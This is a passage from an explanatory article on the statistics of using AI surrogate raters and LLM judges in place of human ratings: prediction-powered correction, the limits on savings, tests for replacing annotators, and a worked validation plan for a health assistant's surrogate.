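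This surrogate is far too lenient, but that doesn't bias the estimate, because the formula adds the surrogate's average on one set of cases and subtracts its average on the other. If both sets are random samples of the same cases, the two averages cancel over many repetitions and leave the human average. Even a surrogate that approved everything would give 100 + (66 − 100) = 66%, the same result as the human sample alone.

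The cancellation fails if the small set isn't random. Suppose the surrogate overrates short answers by 5 points and long ones by 25, and half of the answers are long, so its average bias is 15 points. If people rate only short answers because they are quicker to read, the correction removes only 5 points and the estimate ends up 10 points too high.

### How much the surrogate saves

If a surrogate's ratings are mostly noise, subtracting them makes the estimate less precise. Developers can avoid this by giving the surrogate a weight w:

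estimate = mean human rating on the small set + w × (mean surrogate rating on the large set − mean surrogate rating on the small set).

Setting w to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the surrogate. Write σₕ and σₛ for the standard deviations of the human and surrogate ratings, c for their correlation and n for the number of human ratings. If simulated ratings are unlimited, the variance of the estimate (its standard error squared) is

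(σₕ² − 2wcσₕσₛ + w²σₛ²) / n.

The variance is smallest when w = cσₕ/σₛ, where it equals σₕ²(1 − c²)/n. Human ratings alone would give a variance of σₕ²/n, so n human ratings combined with the surrogate are as precise as n/(1 − c²) human ratings without it.

| Correlation c | What 100 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The first row roughly matches what Peng and colleagues' digital twins achieved with over 500 earlier answers from each person. Nobody appears to have measured c for Centaur on ratings of AI outputs. In the health example, c is 0.66 and the best weight is 0.73. The estimate from 400 human ratings is then as precise as one from about 700, and the margin of error falls from 4.6 points to 3.5.

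Because the number of simulated ratings is finite, c² in the formula becomes c²/(1 + n/N), where n is the number of human ratings and N is the number of simulated ones. At c = 0.9, ten simulated ratings per human rating multiply the value of the human ratings by 3.8, and a hundred multiply it by 5.0. Beyond that, only a better surrogate or more people would help much.

A surrogate can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of human ratings needed. Suppose people approve 90% of answers and a surrogate approves a random 90%. They agree 82% of the time and their averages match, but c is zero, so the surrogate saves no ratings. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that judges that save no ratings can exist at any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100%.

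Averaging several ratings from one model can raise c by removing random variation. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had a judge model score each answer eight times, and its accuracy at picking the best of four answers rose from 71.7% to 81.5%. Part of the gain came from a drop in ties, which they counted as errors, from 20.4% of cases to 4.5%. Repeated votes between two answers barely helped the small model that Yang and colleagues tested.

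### Why a judge rarely beats twice the data

Developers most want help evaluating new systems, which may be better than any available judge model. When they are, an uncorrected judge can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, system A 85% and system B 95%, and both systems are right whenever the judge is. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A loses marks only on the 5% of questions that A gets right and the judge gets wrong, so it scores 95%. B loses marks on 15% for the same reason and scores 85%.

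Correction removes this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove that in such cases it can't do better than doubling the value of the trusted labels. They make three main assumptions:

- Each output is either good or bad, and a trusted label settles which.
- The labelled cases are a random sample, and the method must be right on average without modelling which cases are hard.
- The judge matches the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds.

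The argument, in a simplified form, runs as follows:

1. No method that is right on average can beat the optimally weighted correction, so the saving is at most 1/(1 − c²). This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of such estimates.
2. Replace each of the judge's verdicts with q, the share of answers given that verdict that are really good. No other use of the verdict predicts the label better, so this can't lower c.
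3. The average squared error of these predictions is the average of q(1 − q). Someone who guessed "good" with probability q would be wrong 2q(1 − q) of the time, so the squared error is half of this guessing error.
4. Let b be the share of outputs that are good. The judge is wrong at least 1 − b of the time, and Dorner and colleagues show that the guessing error must then be at least 1 − b too. The squared error is therefore at least (1 − b)/2.
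5. For these predictions, 1 − c² equals the squared error divided by the variance of the labels, b(1 − b). It is therefore at least 1/(2b), and the saving is at most 2b, which can't exceed 2.

For example, suppose 90 of a system's 100 answers are good, and a judge rejects all 10 bad answers and 10 of the good ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, as often as the system, but half of its rejections are wrong. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.67 with the human labels, so each human label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used alone.

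The limit on savings is higher for better judges. A judge that makes half as many errors as the system it evaluates could cut the number of human ratings needed by up to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier on exam questions and chat comparisons, and usually found savings below a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the system. The main exceptions were leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

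#### When the target is opinion

The mathematics also applies to human preference if "good" means that a person preferred the system's answer to a rival's. But the third assumption then often fails, because b is now a win rate rather than a measure of ability. Suppose a new assistant wins 55% of comparisons and a surrogate predicts raters' choices correctly 70% of the time. The surrogate is then right more often than the assistant wins, so the limit of two no longer applies.

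The saving is still 1/(1 − c²), and disagreement between people usually keeps c low. When raters split evenly overall and the surrogate errs equally in both directions, c is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Agreement of 70% therefore gives a c of 0.4 and a saving factor of only 1.19. Agreement would have to exceed 85% to more than double the value of human ratings. In the AlpacaFarm study, a person matched the majority of three others about 66% of the time.

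Even a surrogate that predicts opinion perfectly can reduce the number of human ratings needed by only a limited factor. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the new assistant on half of the pairs and 20% prefer it on the other half, and the surrogate predicts these percentages exactly. Individual ratings have a variance of 0.25, of which the percentages explain 0.09. The squared correlation between the surrogate's predictions and individual ratings, c², is therefore 0.36, which reduces the number of ratings needed by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56. Asking five people about each pair would raise the correlation, but it would take five times as many ratings per pair, so the total needed would not fall any further.

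*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussman and Liang, 2018) reached a similar conclusion about older automatic metrics. A perfect metric would have reduced the number of human ratings needed to about a third. With the metrics available, removing the noise from people's ratings would have reduced it to about two-thirds. Measuring how much editing a sentence needed, instead of asking for a score, cut the variance between annotators to about a third.

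### Testing whether a model may replace an annotator

Some developers want a yes-or-no decision on whether a model can do an annotator's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, compare how closely the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators.
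2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the annotator's figure minus an allowance, ε, for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

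The result can depend heavily on ε. Suppose that, against each of three annotators, the model is closer on 20 of 100 items, the annotator is closer on 25 and they tie on 55. The model is then at least as close as the annotator on 75% of items, and the annotator is at least as close as the model on 80%. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. With the same results, the model passes if the annotators are experts and fails if they are crowd workers.

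Skewed ratings can also make the test misleading. In one set of summaries, 89% of people's ratings for consistency were the top score. A small Mistral model passed on consistency because it also gave mostly top scores, though across the whole dataset its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. They also warn that researchers could help a model pass by choosing weak annotators.

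The test has a more basic problem when used to evaluate human surrogates, because the model it scores highest is a poor simulation of a person. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect score by always giving the majority answer, or the average on a numerical scale, and no individual is that consistent.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's rating and checks how much agreement falls. By default, a model fails if it raises disagreement by more than 10%. With step-by-step prompting, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 49 of those 71 the model raised agreement above the human level. A stricter version also fails models that raise agreement too much, which makes it a better test of a surrogate.

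A model can pass the test overall and still fit some groups poorly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but three of the four failed among Latinx raters. A model that answers at random can also pass when human agreement is below 0.1 on a scale where 0 means chance, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is above 0.2. Neither this test nor the original can detect errors that the model shares with people.

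### A validation plan for one surrogate rater

If the company with the health assistant wants to keep using its surrogate, it should first write down which raters the surrogate stands in for, what guidelines they follow and which answers matter. It should also freeze the surrogate's version and keep the test ratings out of the surrogate's training data.

To estimate average approval to within 3 points, the company would need about 960 ratings from people alone. If the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, it needs about 550. It can estimate the correlation from the 400 ratings it already has, then draw the other 150 at random. People should rate under supervision, so that they don't have a chatbot do the rating.

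The overall correction of −11 points can be badly wrong for subgroups. The surrogate could overstate approval by 5 points on 80% of answers and by 35 points on the other 20%, perhaps those to people writing in a second language. Applying −11 to everyone would then leave the second group's approval overstated by 24 points. A group that makes up 5% of users would contribute only about 27 of the 550 ratings, so the company should sample extra answers for each group it cares about. About 300 ratings per group would give a margin of 4 points if the surrogate tracks that group as well as it tracks everyone else. When calculating the overall average, the company should weight each group by its real share of users. It should also run a similar check for differences between groups of raters.

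Rare, severe failures need a separate search. If 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 550 has a 58% chance of containing none. Even finding none in 3,000 would be compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The company could instead have doctors write 200 dangerous answers, mix them with ordinary ones and give them to both raters and the surrogate. This would show whether the surrogate misses the dangers that people miss, but not how often dangerous answers occur, so doctors should also review any real answer that a user, a judge model or the surrogate flags.

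The company also needs a generative test, in which the surrogate rates a whole shift's answers with only its own earlier ratings as history. Half of the answers could contain padding. With 1,000 human ratings of the padded answers and 1,000 of the unpadded ones, the company could measure the effect of padding on people to within about 4 points. If padding raises people's approval by 8 points and the surrogate's by 1, the surrogate fails the test. The company could use the same human ratings to check whether the surrogate's ratings drift over a shift as people's do.

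If the company plans to train the assistant on the surrogate's ratings, it should check for over-optimisation first. It can have the assistant write several answers to each question, let the surrogate pick its favourite and ask people to rate the winners. The results might look like these invented ones:

| Answers to choose from | Surrogate's approval | Approval after the old −11 correction | People's approval |
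|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 90% | 79% | 73% |
| 16 | 96% | 85% | 74% |
| 64 | 99% | 88% | 68% |

The old correction fails here because the surrogate now selects the answers, and it tends to select those it overrates. The company should stop at 4 or 16 answers and would need new human ratings after any training.

The checks add up quickly:

| Purpose | Human ratings |
|---|---|
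| Average approval | 550 |
| Two small groups | 600 |
| Planted dangerous answers | 200 |
| Padding and long shifts | 2,000 |
| Answers chosen by the surrogate | 1,200 |
| **Total** | **4,550** |

The surrogate saves about 410 ratings in the first row, but validating it takes the 3,400 ratings in the last three rows. If the company only wants to know average approval once, it is better off asking 960 people. A surrogate becomes worthwhile when the company can reuse the validation many times, for example to compare hundreds of rating procedures.

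#### Rechecking after a change

Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge's bias can vary widely between systems, so developers have to estimate it again for each one. A monthly sample of 200 new ratings would be a reasonable start, but it would reliably detect only a large change in the health surrogate's bias, because a shift of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

Another kind of correction uses the surrogate's two error rates. In the original sample, it approved 97% of the answers that people approved and 38% of those they rejected. If those rates stay the same, people's approval is

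(surrogate's approval − 0.38) / (0.97 − 0.38).

Suppose the surrogate's approval rate falls from 78% to 72% after an update. This formula estimates human approval at about 57%, while subtracting the old 11-point gap gives 61%. The update may also have changed the error rates, so only new human ratings can show which estimate is closer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes such error rates in its estimates, and one version lets them differ between kinds of output.

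Replacing the surrogate also requires a new check. Yang and colleagues found that switching from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on one test from 46% to 62%, although the answers being judged were the same. The company can reuse its old human ratings for this check if the new surrogate hasn't trained on them, but it needs new ratings to measure the surrogate's bias on a new assistant's answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how well judge models perform as conditions change.

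### What average correction cannot repair

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average rating but leaves the individual ratings unchanged. In the health example, the surrogate still approves 52 of the 136 sampled answers that people rejected, and subtracting 11 points from the average doesn't identify those 52.

A correction that subtracts the same amount from every score is useless for training a reward model, because under the Bradley–Terry rule only the difference between two answers' scores matters. A surrogate that scores the longer of two answers higher will still do so after the correction. Changing that would require human ratings to measure how the surrogate's error varies with length and with every other feature that training might exploit.

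The correction also cannot fix mistakes in the human ratings it uses. If raters and the surrogate both approve a dangerous answer, the difference between their ratings is zero, so the correction leaves the mistake in place. And it covers only the cases the company sampled from, not a future assistant's answers.
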